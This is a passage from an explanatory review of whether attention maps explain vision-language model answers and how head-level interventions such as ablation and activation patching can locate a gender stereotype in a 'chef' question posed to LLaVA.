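Researchers often offer an attention map as an explanation of a model's answer, but "explanation" can mean several things. A map is plausible if it convinces a viewer. It is predictive if someone who saw only the map could guess what the model answered, or whether the answer was right. It is faithful if it shows what the answer depended on inside the model. The fourth premise of the chef argument, that information about identity shifts the answer, requires a faithful map.

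The overlay on the chef picture is plausible, because anyone who knows the stereotype expects the man's face to matter. It could also be predictive without being faithful. If a head in the last layer attends to whichever person the earlier layers have favoured, its map will match the answer every time without influencing it. A faithful map may look wrong to a viewer, for instance if the model's choice depends on the tiles behind the woman.

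Researchers can test a map's plausibility by checking whether its bright area overlaps with a box that a person drew. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, warn that such tests can give a map a high score for picking out conspicuous objects, regardless of how the model reasoned. In a picture of two people cooking, for example, the people are the most conspicuous objects, so a map could score well just by highlighting them.

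### The original dispute

The debate over whether attention explains a model's answer began with text-only models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small recurrent networks, which processed a text word by word and then used one attention layer to weight the words. The tasks included classifying film reviews as positive or negative and answering questions about a text.

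Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output, and the change in the output when they left the word out. The correlations were mostly weak. Jain and Wallace also looked for other attention weights that would give the same answer. Shuffling a trained model's attention weights often changed its output very little, and for many texts they could construct weights that were very different from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. If one attention map gives the most weight to "terrible" and another to "the", and both lead to the same prediction about a film review, it is hard to call either map the reason for the prediction.

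Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a model learns its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights that a researcher constructs afterwards for a single text don't belong to any trained model. They also argued that an answer can have more than one valid explanation.

To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to reproduce the original predictions with attention as different as possible. This worked to some extent, but the alternative weights were less useful. A simpler network that processed each word separately made worse predictions with these weights than with the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave every word equal weight, and on some tasks the models did about as well as before. Attention maps can't explain much on those tasks, because attention barely improves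 the models' performance.

So even in these small networks, the value of a map depended on the task and the test. Explaining an answer with a map is harder in a vision-language model. LLaVA-1.6-7B has 1,024 attention heads in total, and each layer also has a feed-forward block, so a map of one head, or an average over many, leaves out most of the computation between the picture and the answer.

### Focused attention and correct answers

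In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that a vision-language model is more likely to be right when its attention is tightly focused. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, they averaged the attention from the answer to the image over all heads. They kept the patches that made up the top 30% of this attention, counted the separate groups these patches formed, and subtracted one, so a map with a single group scores 0. They also measured entropy over the individual patches, which is low when a few patches hold most of the attention.

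Across 3,090 questions, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of extra groups and −0.012 with entropy, and both confidence intervals included zero. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a particular object is in a photograph, the two measures predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.501 and 0.505, which is no better than guessing.

One reason may be that focused attention suits only some questions. In about 15% of a sample of LLaVA's failures, the attention formed a single tight block on the relevant object. For example, the model attended only to a chair and answered that there was no chair. In about 22% of the correct answers, the attention was scattered, mostly because the question was about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy.

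Averaging over heads could have hidden a few informative ones. Mann and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with the heads that made the largest direct contributions to the logits. Features of those heads' attention explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness in PaliGemma and less than 1% in the other two models.

A more flexible method, a neural network trained on the maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, did predict correctness on POPE, with an AUROC of 0.725. So the maps contain some information about whether the answer is right, but not in a form that a viewer could see. A probe on the residual stream scored much higher, 0.956, at the best layer. A linear probe on the final layer scored only 0.620, lower than the network trained on attention maps.

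Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of image patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They conclude that the models need attention to extract features from the image, even though the attention's shape doesn't predict whether the answer will be right.

The drop in accuracy from masking the most-attended 30% of patches is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study does not report the effect of masking a random 30%. Hiding that much of any picture is likely to remove something relevant. The most-attended patches are also not always the most useful, because some are attention sinks. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations and drops, but they come from the same experiments and are not independent confirmation.

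### Attending to the right place and answering wrongly

Focused attention can still fall in the wrong place. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured where attention fell, using questions for which people had drawn boxes around the evidence in the picture. In the deeper layers, patches inside the boxes received much more attention than patches outside them. This was true whether the model answered correctly or not, so a convincing map can accompany a wrong answer.

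Liu and colleagues then used attention to improve the answers. They used about 100 annotated examples to find the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the boxes. For each new question, they averaged those layers' maps, removed isolated bright patches, and darkened the parts of the picture that received little attention. Then they asked the question again with the edited picture. The share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight models on four sets of questions about text in photographs and documents.

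The largest gain, from 38.5% to 49.6%, was in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Because of memory problems, Liu and colleagues used attention from Qwen2.5-VL to edit the pictures for the LLaVA and InternVL models, so this gain isn't good evidence about LLaVA's own attention. But the four Qwen and Gemma models, which had no such problem, also improved, by 4.6 to 6.5 points. If their original maps had fully explained their answers, darkening areas that already received little attention should have made little difference.

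Attention from the last layer was worse at locating the evidence. In the 7B LLaVA model, attention from the chosen layers distinguished evidence patches from other patches with an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.708 for an earlier method that uses the last layer. In Gemma3-4B, the scores were 0.800 and 0.512. Mann and colleagues also found that LLaVA's attention to the image sharpens in layer 2 and spreads out again in the last layer. If the four heads in the chef study are in LLaVA's last layer, their attention maps are less likely to explain the answer.

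A counting study gives a clearer idea of what can go wrong after a model attends to the right place. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made no mistakes on the original pictures. On the edited ones, they averaged 17% accuracy on the benchmark's counting and illusion questions, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version.

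Vo and colleagues examined attention in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they showed it an Audi logo with five rings instead of four, its final layer attended strongly to all five, but it answered "4". They give several other examples but do not count how often this happens. They took the attention weights of the answer token. If these are the weights computed when "4" is fed back into the model as input, they were computed after the model chose its answer and cannot show what led to that choice.

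A probing experiment gives better support for their interpretation. They trained probes to distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals using the internal vectors of a small LLaVA-OneVision model. The probes were 95% accurate on the vision encoder's output and 89% accurate on the decoder's last layer. Although the vectors contained this information, the model itself did no better than chance, because it answered "four" for more than 99% of the five-legged animals.

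Removing the background from the edited pictures raised the five models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%, so the familiar answer came partly from the background. An attention map that is bright only on the rings or legs would not show this influence.

The models applied the generalisation that dogs have four legs to a dog with five, which resembles applying a stereotype to a person. A model could attend equally to both cooks and still choose the man because it associates chefs with men. The evenness of an attention map therefore does not prove whether an answer is stereotyped.

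### Results in favour of attention

Other results suggest that attention does differ between right and wrong answers. In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured attention between image patches, averaged over heads. They drew a link between two patches whenever the attention from one to the other was at least 0.1. On photographs from POPE, the share of links that touched the object in the question averaged 13.1% across 100 correct answers and 4.2% across 100 wrong ones.

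Xi and colleagues conclude that models often fail because they attend too little to the relevant region. But the size of the object could produce the same difference. Suppose an object covers a fraction p of the patches and the links fall at random. The share of links with at least one end on the object is then:

share = 1 − (1 − p)²

An object that covers 6.8% of the picture would get 13.1% of the links, and one that covers 2.1% would get 4.2%. Small objects are harder to recognise, so the wrong answers may involve smaller objects. POPE also asks about objects that aren't in the photograph, which have no region for links to touch. Xi and colleagues don't say how they handled these questions. If they counted the share of links as zero, having more of these questions among the wrong answers would lower the average for wrong answers.

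In models like LLaVA, the image comes before the question, so attention between image patches can't depend on the question. This attention therefore can't show the model searching for the object the question is about. At most, it shows how much the decoder had processed that part of the picture before reaching the question.

The same paper contains some of the strongest evidence against drawing strong conclusions from attention maps. Xi and colleagues replaced the attention scores of selected heads with random noise and tested the models on VMC-Bench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about images. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31.

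| Layers with noise | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.7 |
| 2 to 7 | 36.3 |
| 18 to 23 | 50.7 |
| 22 to 31 | 49.3 |

The researchers chose their preferred layers and heads after trying several options, so the small gains may be due to chance. Still, the model did about as well with noise in many of its later heads as without it. An attention map from one of these heads may look meaningful even though the model's accuracy on this benchmark hardly depends on the head. This isn't true of all attention heads, since accuracy dropped sharply with noise in layers 2 to 7.

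Ky and colleagues make a different case for attention. The usual test of faithfulness is to remove the image patches that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the model becomes less confident in its answer. They point out that a perfect explanation can fail this test, because if the model can answer from the words alone, removing the right patches doesn't lower its confidence.

Their own measure tests whether the highest-ranked patches and words matter in combination. If f is the model's confidence in its answer, then:

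interaction = f(both removed) − f(patches removed) − f(words removed) + f(nothing removed)

The table shows two made-up cases.

| | Nothing removed | Patches removed | Words removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Needs only the words | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Ky and colleagues repeat the calculation while removing more and more of the input, and again while adding parts to an empty input, then average the results. They applied this to explanation methods in three models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, on three benchmarks. After they adjusted for differences between models and datasets, AttnLRP was the best method, with a coefficient of 0.029. Two newer methods designed for vision-language models, LLaVA-CAM and TAM, had a coefficient of 0.008.

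AttnLRP traces relevance backwards from the answer through the whole network, so it uses far more than attention weights. Its success is a good reason to prefer it to the newer methods, but not to trust a heatmap of four heads. The measure itself could be used on the chef question to test whether the word "chef" and the patches showing the man together raise the model's confidence in "man" by more than the sum of their separate effects.

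### Whether the results conflict

The studies reach different verdicts on attention partly because they measured different things.

| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mann and colleagues | How concentrated the answer's attention to the image is | No correlation with correctness |
| Liu and colleagues | How much attention the evidence gets compared with the rest of the picture | More, in right and wrong answers |
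| Xi and colleagues | Share of links between patches that touch the object | Higher in right answers |
| Ky and colleagues | Joint effect of the patches and words an explanation ranks highest | AttnLRP beats newer methods |

The first three results could all be true of one model. For example, a model might give the evidence five times as much attention per patch as the background when it answers correctly, and three times as much when it answers incorrectly. Liu and colleagues would find that the model attends to the evidence in both cases, while a comparison like Xi and colleagues' would find a difference between right and wrong answers. Mann and colleagues' measures could miss both the attention to the evidence and the difference, because a tight block of attention scores the same whether it falls on the right object or the wrong one.

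The masking and noise results are also compatible. Masking a patch can remove its information from every head, whereas adding noise to some heads leaves that information available to the others. A picture can therefore be essential to the answer even if many individual heads are not.

None of these experiments involves a choice between two people, and the chef question has no obvious equivalent of correctness. The closest test would be whether a head's man-minus-woman contrast predicts the logit difference D between "man" and "woman". Showing *VIGNETTE*'s 75 man-and-woman pictures in both orders would give 150 pairs of numbers for every head. If the contrast predicted D for questions about a stereotyped role but not a neutral one, the map would at least be predictive, though the head might still reflect a preference that arose elsewhere.

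### Gender cues in the tokens that matter

Ji and colleagues (2025) come closer to the chef question in *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis and Multi-Round Dialogue Evaluation*. They tested four LLaVA models on photographs from FACET, a Meta dataset labeled with people's occupations and apparent gender. They asked a question that didn't mention gender and used gradients to select the image tokens that contributed most to the answer. They then used a second round of dialogue to score how much those tokens revealed about the person's gender.

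The scores matched the models' errors, in that gaps in accuracy between men and women coincided with differences in how much the models relied on gender cues. This is better evidence than a face highlighted on an attention map, because it connects the parts of the picture that influence an answer to a measured difference in how the model treats men and women. It also fits Marin-Llobet and colleagues' finding, using LALS, that image tokens carry gender associations.

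However, Ji and colleagues focused on the 12 occupations with the most bias. The agreement may be weaker for other occupations, and some of the 12 may have had large gaps partly by chance.

The tokens could also reveal gender without the model using it. A person's face reveals gender along with age and expression, so any model that relies on faces will score highly. The choice of photographs could also account for some of the pattern. If the pictures of male nurses showed fewer uniforms, a model would have to rely more on their faces and bodies, and it would probably also make more mistakes. Editing photographs to change only the person's gender would test this.

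Recognising a nurse is also a different task from choosing whom to hire, because the photograph contains evidence of the right answer.

Ji and colleagues selected image tokens by gradient and did not report results for individual heads, so their findings are consistent with either four or four hundred heads carrying the gender information to the answer.

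## Testing heads by intervention

Gender cues in a picture could influence the answer through a few heads or through hundreds. We can determine which by altering the heads, but not from an attention map alone. Suppose altering the four heads from the chef study removes most of the stereotype effect, and altering other heads does not. Then information passing through those four heads shifts the answer, as the fourth premise requires, and the effect is concentrated in them, as the fifth requires.

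### Removing, blocking and rescaling

The simplest intervention is zero ablation. The researcher runs the model on the picture and the question, replaces one head's output with zeros before it joins the residual stream, lets the later layers run as usual, and records the new logit difference D. A large change in D suggests that this answer depends on the head.

Zero ablation can mislead because later layers do not normally receive zeros from the ablated head. Suppose the head writes 5.1 into one entry of the residual stream when the man is on the left and 4.9 when the woman is. Only the difference of 0.2 carries information about the two people, but zeroing the head also removes a constant of about 5 that later layers may depend on. The answer could then change for reasons unrelated to gender.

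Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many inputs. In this example the head would always output 5.0, which removes the difference and keeps the constant. The average has to include both left–right orders, because an average over only pictures with the man on the left would still reflect his position. Kim and colleagues used a narrower version that removes only what a head gets from the picture. They replaced the head's image keys and values with averages from 100 photographs, so the head still divides its attention fairly naturally but receives nothing specific to the current picture.

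Attention blocking stops chosen positions from attending to chosen others. The researcher sets the scores between them to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those attention weights zero. This tests whether the model needs information to pass between them. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used it to trace how information moves from picture to question to answer in LLaVA, blocking every head in nine neighbouring layers at once. Blocking the last position's attention to the question lowered the probability of the right answer by up to about 30% in one task, but blocking its attention to itself made almost no difference.

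Nine layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B contain 288 heads, so these experiments are good evidence about positions and layers but weak evidence about individual heads. Blocking also causes the softmax to share the freed weight among the remaining tokens, and some of the drop in probability may come from the extra attention they get. If the probability doesn't drop, the same information may have arrived by another route.

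Rescaling leaves every position visible but changes how much attention each one gets. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) used it in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* to study why LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "yes" too often. In the last eight layers, they moved all the attention on tokens before the image, much of it on attention sinks, to the image and the question, in proportion to the attention each already had.

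On HallusionBench, where "yes" is the correct answer to 42% of the questions, the share of "yes" answers fell from 90% to 60% and accuracy rose from 45.6% to 53.3%. Accuracy improved on five of the six main benchmarks but fell from 79.0% to 72.8% on MME, which has more questions about recognising landmarks, films and scenes. When Chan and colleagues removed the same attention without redistributing it, the model still answered "yes" 89% of the time on HallusionBench.

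Some arithmetic helps explain the difference. Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its attention on a sink, 0.1 on the image and 0.2 on the question. Redistributing the 0.7 proportionally raises the other two to 0.33 and 0.67, which more than triples what the head passes on from each. Removing the 0.7 takes away only the sink's content, which is close to nothing. The experiment therefore shows that strengthening late heads can change the answer, but not which heads matter, because it changes all 256 heads in those layers together.

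The bias towards "yes" resembles a preference for "man" whatever the job. If rescaling reduced such a preference in the chef case, D could fall equally for "chef" and "employee", leaving the stereotype effect S unchanged. Nor would a failed attempt at rescaling rule out the heads' involvement. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) found that, in most of the models it covers, the heads that write image evidence into the answer are mainly later ones. But steering attention did not stop models from giving the expected answer when a natural photograph showed something else.

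### Patching one head in the chef case

Activation patching replaces a head's output in one run with its output from a run on a different input. The replacement is at least a vector that the head really produces. For the stereotype effect, the two runs can use the same picture and differ only in the role:

1. Ask the chef question and record D. Suppose it is 1.2.
2. Ask the employee question about the same picture, record D, and store the head's output at the position that produces "man" or "woman". Suppose D is −0.4.
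3. Ask the chef question again, inserting the stored output in place of the head's own. Suppose D is now 1.0.

The gap between the first two runs is the stereotype effect, 1.6. The patch closes 0.2 of it:

share = (1.2 − 1.0) / (1.2 − (−0.4)) = 0.2 / 1.6 = 12.5%

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula, in which 1 means that the patch moves the logit difference all the way to the other run's value. If 1,024 heads shared the effect equally, each would account for about 0.1%, so 12.5% is a lot for one head, though it leaves seven eighths of the effect unexplained. The heads' shares need not add up to 100%, because heads can affect one another.

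For a head in the last layer, patching that one position is enough. An earlier head might act through the question's words instead, so it has to be patched from the role word onwards. This works best when both roles have the same number of tokens, because the positions then line up.

Even a clear result has two possible explanations. The head might carry information about the man's gender that matters more when the job is chef, or it might only carry the word "chef" forward, leaving other components to combine it with gender. The fourth premise is about identity information, so testing it requires a second patch in which the picture changes and the question stays the same.

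In this made-up example, the second picture is an edited copy with the two people's genders exchanged. If the answer options are "man" and "woman", the exchange may not change the answer, because a model that prefers the man will answer "man" for both pictures. The options should therefore be "left" and "right", and D becomes the score for "left" minus the score for "right". The patch inserts the head's output from the edited picture into the run on the original.

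| Question | D, man on left | D, man on right | D, man on left, head patched | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Employee | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The patch shifts both answers, so the head passes on gender information for both questions. Only the extra 0.2 for "chef" could reflect a stereotype about chefs. Swapping the genders changes D by 1.6 for "chef" and 0.6 for "employee", so 1.0 of the change depends on the role, and the head accounts for a fifth of that. The test works only if the model can reliably distinguish left from right.

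The same patches should be repeated with the man starting on the right, because otherwise patching can pick out heads that simply favour one answer. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), which patches heads for questions about where objects are, balances its two answers for this reason.

Patching can also create an unnatural state, since it combines one head's output from the employee run with everything else from the chef run, and that combination might never occur in normal use. It usually disturbs the model much less than zero ablation does, but a surprising result is still worth checking with mean ablation.

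### Controls

A change of 12.5% means little until we know what other heads do. The natural comparison is with random heads from the same layer. If b of R random choices have at least as large an effect as the chosen head, then:

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

A single head can be compared with only the 31 others in its layer, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 3%. A group of four is easier to test because it can be compared with 20,475 groups of four drawn from the other 28 heads.

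Comparing a chosen set of heads with one random set isn't enough. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, redirected the attention of 100 heads at a time in Qwen3-VL-8B, first to the part of an image that held the right answer and then to a wrong part. Their score is the difference in the probability of the right answer between the two cases. It ranged from −0.34 to +0.84 for random sets drawn from the same layers, so a single random set could have made almost any chosen set look special or useless, depending on the draw.

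The researcher should also choose the heads using one set of pictures and measure their effect on another, because the largest of 1,024 measured effects is large partly by chance.

General damage to the model is harder to detect, because it may push D towards zero for both "chef" and "employee". S then also falls to zero, as it would if the intervention had completely removed the stereotype. D compares only two words, so it would not show that the model now prefers a third, such as "kitchen". *ViD* (2026), which compares ways of changing attention between image and text, includes a similar case. One attention pattern got a high score, which means little gender bias, but its coverage was only 0.2%, presumably because it almost never led to a usable answer.

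*VIGNETTE*'s factuality questions would be a good check because they use similar pictures. If removing the four heads halves S but also stops the model from identifying which person is holding the pan, the model probably uses those heads for ordinary image understanding. Gender recognition needs a separate check, because a model can't favour the man if it can't tell him from the woman.

### Stereotype heads in text-only models

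*Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of test to language research. Causal mediation analysis changes a cue in the input and splits the resulting change in the output into an indirect effect, which passes through a chosen component, and a direct effect, which takes every other path. Activation patching is one way to measure the indirect effect. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vig and colleagues found gender bias in GPT-2 concentrated in about 4% of its neurons. A neuron is a single number inside a layer, so this figure is not a count of heads.

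Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias A-head?*, looked at heads directly in BERT, GPT-2 Small and two versions of LLaMA-2. They multiplied each head's output by a number m, normally 1, and calculated how fast a bias measure changes as m changes:

head score = rate of change of |SEAT| as m increases

SEAT compares the vectors a model produces for different words. For each word, such as "emotional" or "doctor", it takes the average similarity to female words minus the average similarity to male words. It then takes the difference in this value between words stereotyped as female and words stereotyped as male, and divides it by the standard deviation. A positive head score predicts that removing the head would reduce the bias.

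One calculation scores every head, so the method takes little compute. But the score is a slope at m = 1, so it predicts the effect of a tiny change better than the effect of removing the head completely. Yang and colleagues tested removal in BERT, where 45 of the 144 heads had positive scores. Perplexity in the table measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Heads masked in BERT | SEAT | Perplexity |
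|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| 3 with the lowest scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Masking the top three heads reduced the bias measure by about 10% with little loss of performance. Accuracy on a standard set of language tasks stayed close to normal, with the clearest drop on a test of logical inference, from 69.1% to 67.5%. Masking the other 42 heads as well did not reduce the bias measure further and made the model much worse at predicting text.

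The table is evidence that three heads have a modest effect that three random heads lack. Yang and colleagues infer that a small set of heads encodes most of the bias, but the masking results don't support "most", since about 90% of the SEAT score remained even after they masked every head with a positive score.

They also used SEAT both to choose the heads and to test them, which favours their method. They therefore repeated the test with a measure based on the probabilities BERT assigns to "she" and "he". Masking the top ten heads lowered the bias for maths and arts from 1.23 to 0.86, but left it at 1.39 for career and family and slightly raised it for science and arts. Masking all 45 heads raised the bias for career and family to 1.57.

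Another experiment in the paper is close to the identity swap needed for the chef case. Yang and colleagues took sentences such as "women are emotional", replaced "women" with "men", and compared how strongly "emotional" attended to each. In one BERT head, the normalised weight was 0.0167 for "women" and 0.0073 for "men". Across 500 sentences, the heads with positive scores showed significantly higher attention in the stereotyped version, and the other heads did not. This comparison is much cleaner in text than in pictures because only one word changes. But the experiment again measures attention, so it supports the first two premises more than the fourth.

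The masking results also come from a model that fills in blanks and doesn't write answers. D'Souza found that disabling a stereotype probe hardly changed the preferences of GPT-2 or Llama, which do write answers, so the masking results may not apply to models of that kind.

*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) offers a useful design from machine translation. Researchers removed growing numbers of heads that respond to gender cues, alongside random heads, and tracked the probability of the right and wrong grammatical gender. They analysed cases where the right gender fitted the stereotype separately from cases where it didn't. Like comparing "chef" with "employee", this split separates heads that handle gender from heads that handle it in a stereotyped way.

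### Why single heads can look dispensable

LLaVA's heads may still matter to S even if removing each one in turn barely changes it. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, cutting off one head at a time from the image while the model named the main object in a photograph. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit, even though the model needed information from the picture to name the object.

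One possible reason is that many heads each contribute a little. If 40 heads each add 0.03 to a stereotype effect of 1.6, each accounts for less than 2% of the effect, but together they account for three quarters.

Another problem is compensation, where a later head makes up for part of the effect of a removed one. Suppose head A adds 0.8 to D and a later head B adds 0.1. Removing A changes B's input, and B then adds 0.7. D falls by only 0.2, so A looks minor. Removing B alone lowers D by 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 0.9, three times the sum of the separate effects. To detect compensation, the researcher can remove A while holding B's output at its original value. D then falls by the full 0.8.

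*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes 32 heads that a model uses when it names shapes in an image. They were nearly sufficient for this task but not necessary, because the model had a second route. When these were almost the only heads that could attend to the image, the model gave the expected answer 95.1% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random heads. When the researchers instead blocked the 32 heads from the image, the model still gave the expected answer 88.2% of the time. The rate fell to 2.6% only when they also blocked a set of earlier text tokens.

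This affects what "concentrated" means in the fifth premise. Four heads could be enough to produce a stereotyped answer even if removing them would not prevent one. Kim and colleagues counted how many heads they had to switch on to restore at least 80% of the answer's logit, and how many they had to switch off to push it below 20%. The second number, which is the relevant one for a developer who wants to remove a stereotype, was much larger, and the gap grew with the size of the model.

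Testing every group of heads is impossible, since 1,024 heads form more than half a million pairs alone, so Kim and colleagues fitted their linear model to random groups. They switched off 75% of the heads 10,000 times for each photograph. In all ten vision-language models, the linear model's predictions correlated with the actual logits at 0.88 or more. The estimates also stayed stable when the researchers reworded the question in nine ways, with an average similarity of about 0.95 out of 1. That is encouraging for a study of hiring questions, although naming an object is much simpler than choosing between two people.

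If the four heads in the chef study are in LLaVA's last layer, compensation is a weak explanation for a null result. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so none can respond to the removal of another, and only the feed-forward block and the final normalisation could compensate. If removing all four heads together hardly changed S, they would not be an important source of the stereotype.

### Small groups that change the answer

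Two papers from 2026 report that small groups of heads in vision-language models have large effects. Neither is about stereotypes, but Lietzow and colleagues study a related conflict between what a picture shows and what a model associates with the object. They showed models 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the object was in the picture or what colour it usually is. They tested five models from the Qwen, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families.

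For each picture, they ran both questions and patched heads from one run into the other at the last position. They then selected the heads with unusual effects and set all their outputs to zero. These heads made up between 2.5% and 4.8% of a model's heads, which would be 26 to 49 heads in a model with 1,024. With these heads zeroed, 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour switched to the colour in the picture, while only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the colour in the picture changed.

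The asymmetry is the strongest evidence. If removing the heads had damaged the model generally, it should have disrupted both kinds of answer. The percentage of heads is less informative, because Lietzow and colleagues chose heads more than two standard deviations from the mean on a combined measure of their effects. In any normal distribution, about 4.6% of cases lie that far from the mean, so the cut-off partly determines the group's size.

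They also analysed only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly. LLaVA-NeXT named the usual colour of a recoloured object 21.7% of the time, which leaves at most about 100 of the 469 pictures. The results describe how the model uses stored knowledge when it does so successfully.

A stereotype is also a stored association, so similar heads might bring "chefs are men" into an answer. Some of the heads that Lietzow and colleagues found write the answer word directly, and direct logit attribution could detect heads like these. Others change what information reaches later heads, and only an intervention would show their full effect. But a model might handle a hiring question differently, because it doesn't explicitly ask for stored knowledge as the colour question does.

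*Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) searched for heads that follow the part of an image a model is describing. The study showed Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips, asked about each panel in turn, and scored heads by how much attention they put on the panel in question. It then forced the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads to attend to a chosen panel. The model described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Redirecting five heads worked 36% of the time, and redirecting all of them produced nonsense.

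Gandikota and Bau compared their selected heads with only one random set. Kadir and Sonntag repeated the selection on the same model, compared the result with many random sets, and found that the selected heads steered no better than random ones. However, the two studies used different tasks. Kadir and Sonntag had the model choose among four letters, while Gandikota and Bau had another AI model judge free text. The original finding may therefore still hold for comics, but the claim that these heads are special now needs better evidence.

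The strength of the intervention may be part of the problem. Both studies raised the attention scores of the chosen region so much that the softmax left almost no weight for the question's words. This severely changes any head that normally attends to text, which may explain why the effects of random sets of heads varied so much. In a small trial with weaker steering, Kadir and Sonntag found signs that several selected sets did differ from random ones.

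Their test of necessity gave clearer results. They blocked 100 heads from attending to the image and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell, minus the fall for an unrelated image. Heads chosen by the attention of the question's words, using requests such as "Find the truck", scored about 0.12. Random sets and heads chosen by the attention of the prompt's last token both scored about zero. The 100 heads with the most attention on the image scored −0.002, so high attention to the image is poor evidence that a head is important.

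Blocking the useful heads only at the question and its answer options had as much effect as blocking them everywhere, while blocking them only at the last position had no effect. This matches the route that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found in LLaVA. If the chef question works the same way, a search for stereotype heads should start with the question's words.

Results from Qwen may not carry over to LLaVA. Gandikota and Bau found no comparable group of heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, where redirecting the top heads succeeded 35.3% of the time and redirecting other heads succeeded 26.7% of the time. They suggest that such heads develop only when the vision encoder is trained along with the language model, and they classify LLaVA-NeXT as having a frozen encoder. This seems to conflict with Bi and colleagues' report that LLaVA-NeXT's developers trained the whole model.

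### Interventions on gender in vision-language models

No published study seems to have intervened on individual heads in the text decoder of a vision-language model and measured the effect on a stereotype. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) removes individual heads, but from a vision encoder. Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed gender information in the decoder's image tokens, which combine the outputs of many heads.

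In the nearest test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the activations of whole layers. They showed eight models, including LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, photographs of people at work and asked questions such as "Is there a female nurse in the photo?" They then repeated each question with the opposite gender and mixed part of one run's activations into the other. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, on one set of photographs, the share of the effect that passed through a decoder layer rose from 33% at the first layer to 65% at the last.

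Some of that rise is built into the method, because the last layer's output determines the answer in any model, biased or not.

A bigger problem with treating the effect as a stereotype is that a perfectly fair model would also show a large effect, simply by recognising the person's gender. One version of each question names the person's actual gender and the other names the opposite one, so if the photograph shows one nurse, who is a woman, the right answer changes from "yes" to "no". To measure a stereotype, the researchers would have to compare the effect across occupations or use pictures that don't reveal the person's gender.

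Zhao and colleagues also checked whether their measurements predict where an intervention reduces bias. Across six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correlation was only 0.33, and changing the layer with the second-largest measured effect barely reduced bias. Knowing which layers carry gender information is therefore not enough for a developer to decide what to change, and the same could easily be true of heads.

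The missing test of the chef heads would take little compute. *VIGNETTE*'s 75 pictures of a man and a woman, each in both orders, make 150 inputs. Patching the four heads and 100 random groups from the same layer would take 15,150 runs, plus 300 unpatched ones. For each photograph, Kim and colleagues used 10,000 runs, which took about 50 minutes on one graphics card with LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA-1.6 is slower because it uses more image tokens, but the whole experiment would probably take no more than a day.

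## Telling the text decoder from the vision encoder

The fifth premise also includes the claim that the stereotype arises in the decoder. Even if patching showed that the four heads carry half of the stereotype effect, the association could have come from elsewhere, so a developer who retrained the text decoder might be repairing the wrong part.

### Three possible sources

The association between men and chefs could already be in the image vectors. LLaVA's encoder is a version of CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to their captions. If captions that mention chefs mostly accompany pictures of men, the encoder may give a man in a kitchen a more chef-like vector than a woman in the same kitchen.

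The language model could also have learned the association from text about male chefs before its developers attached the encoder. The encoder would then only have to indicate that the person on the left is a man.

The association could also form where the model combines image and text: in the connector, in cross-attention layers, or in decoder weights that changed during training on images. In that case, neither the vision encoder nor the original language model would have it.

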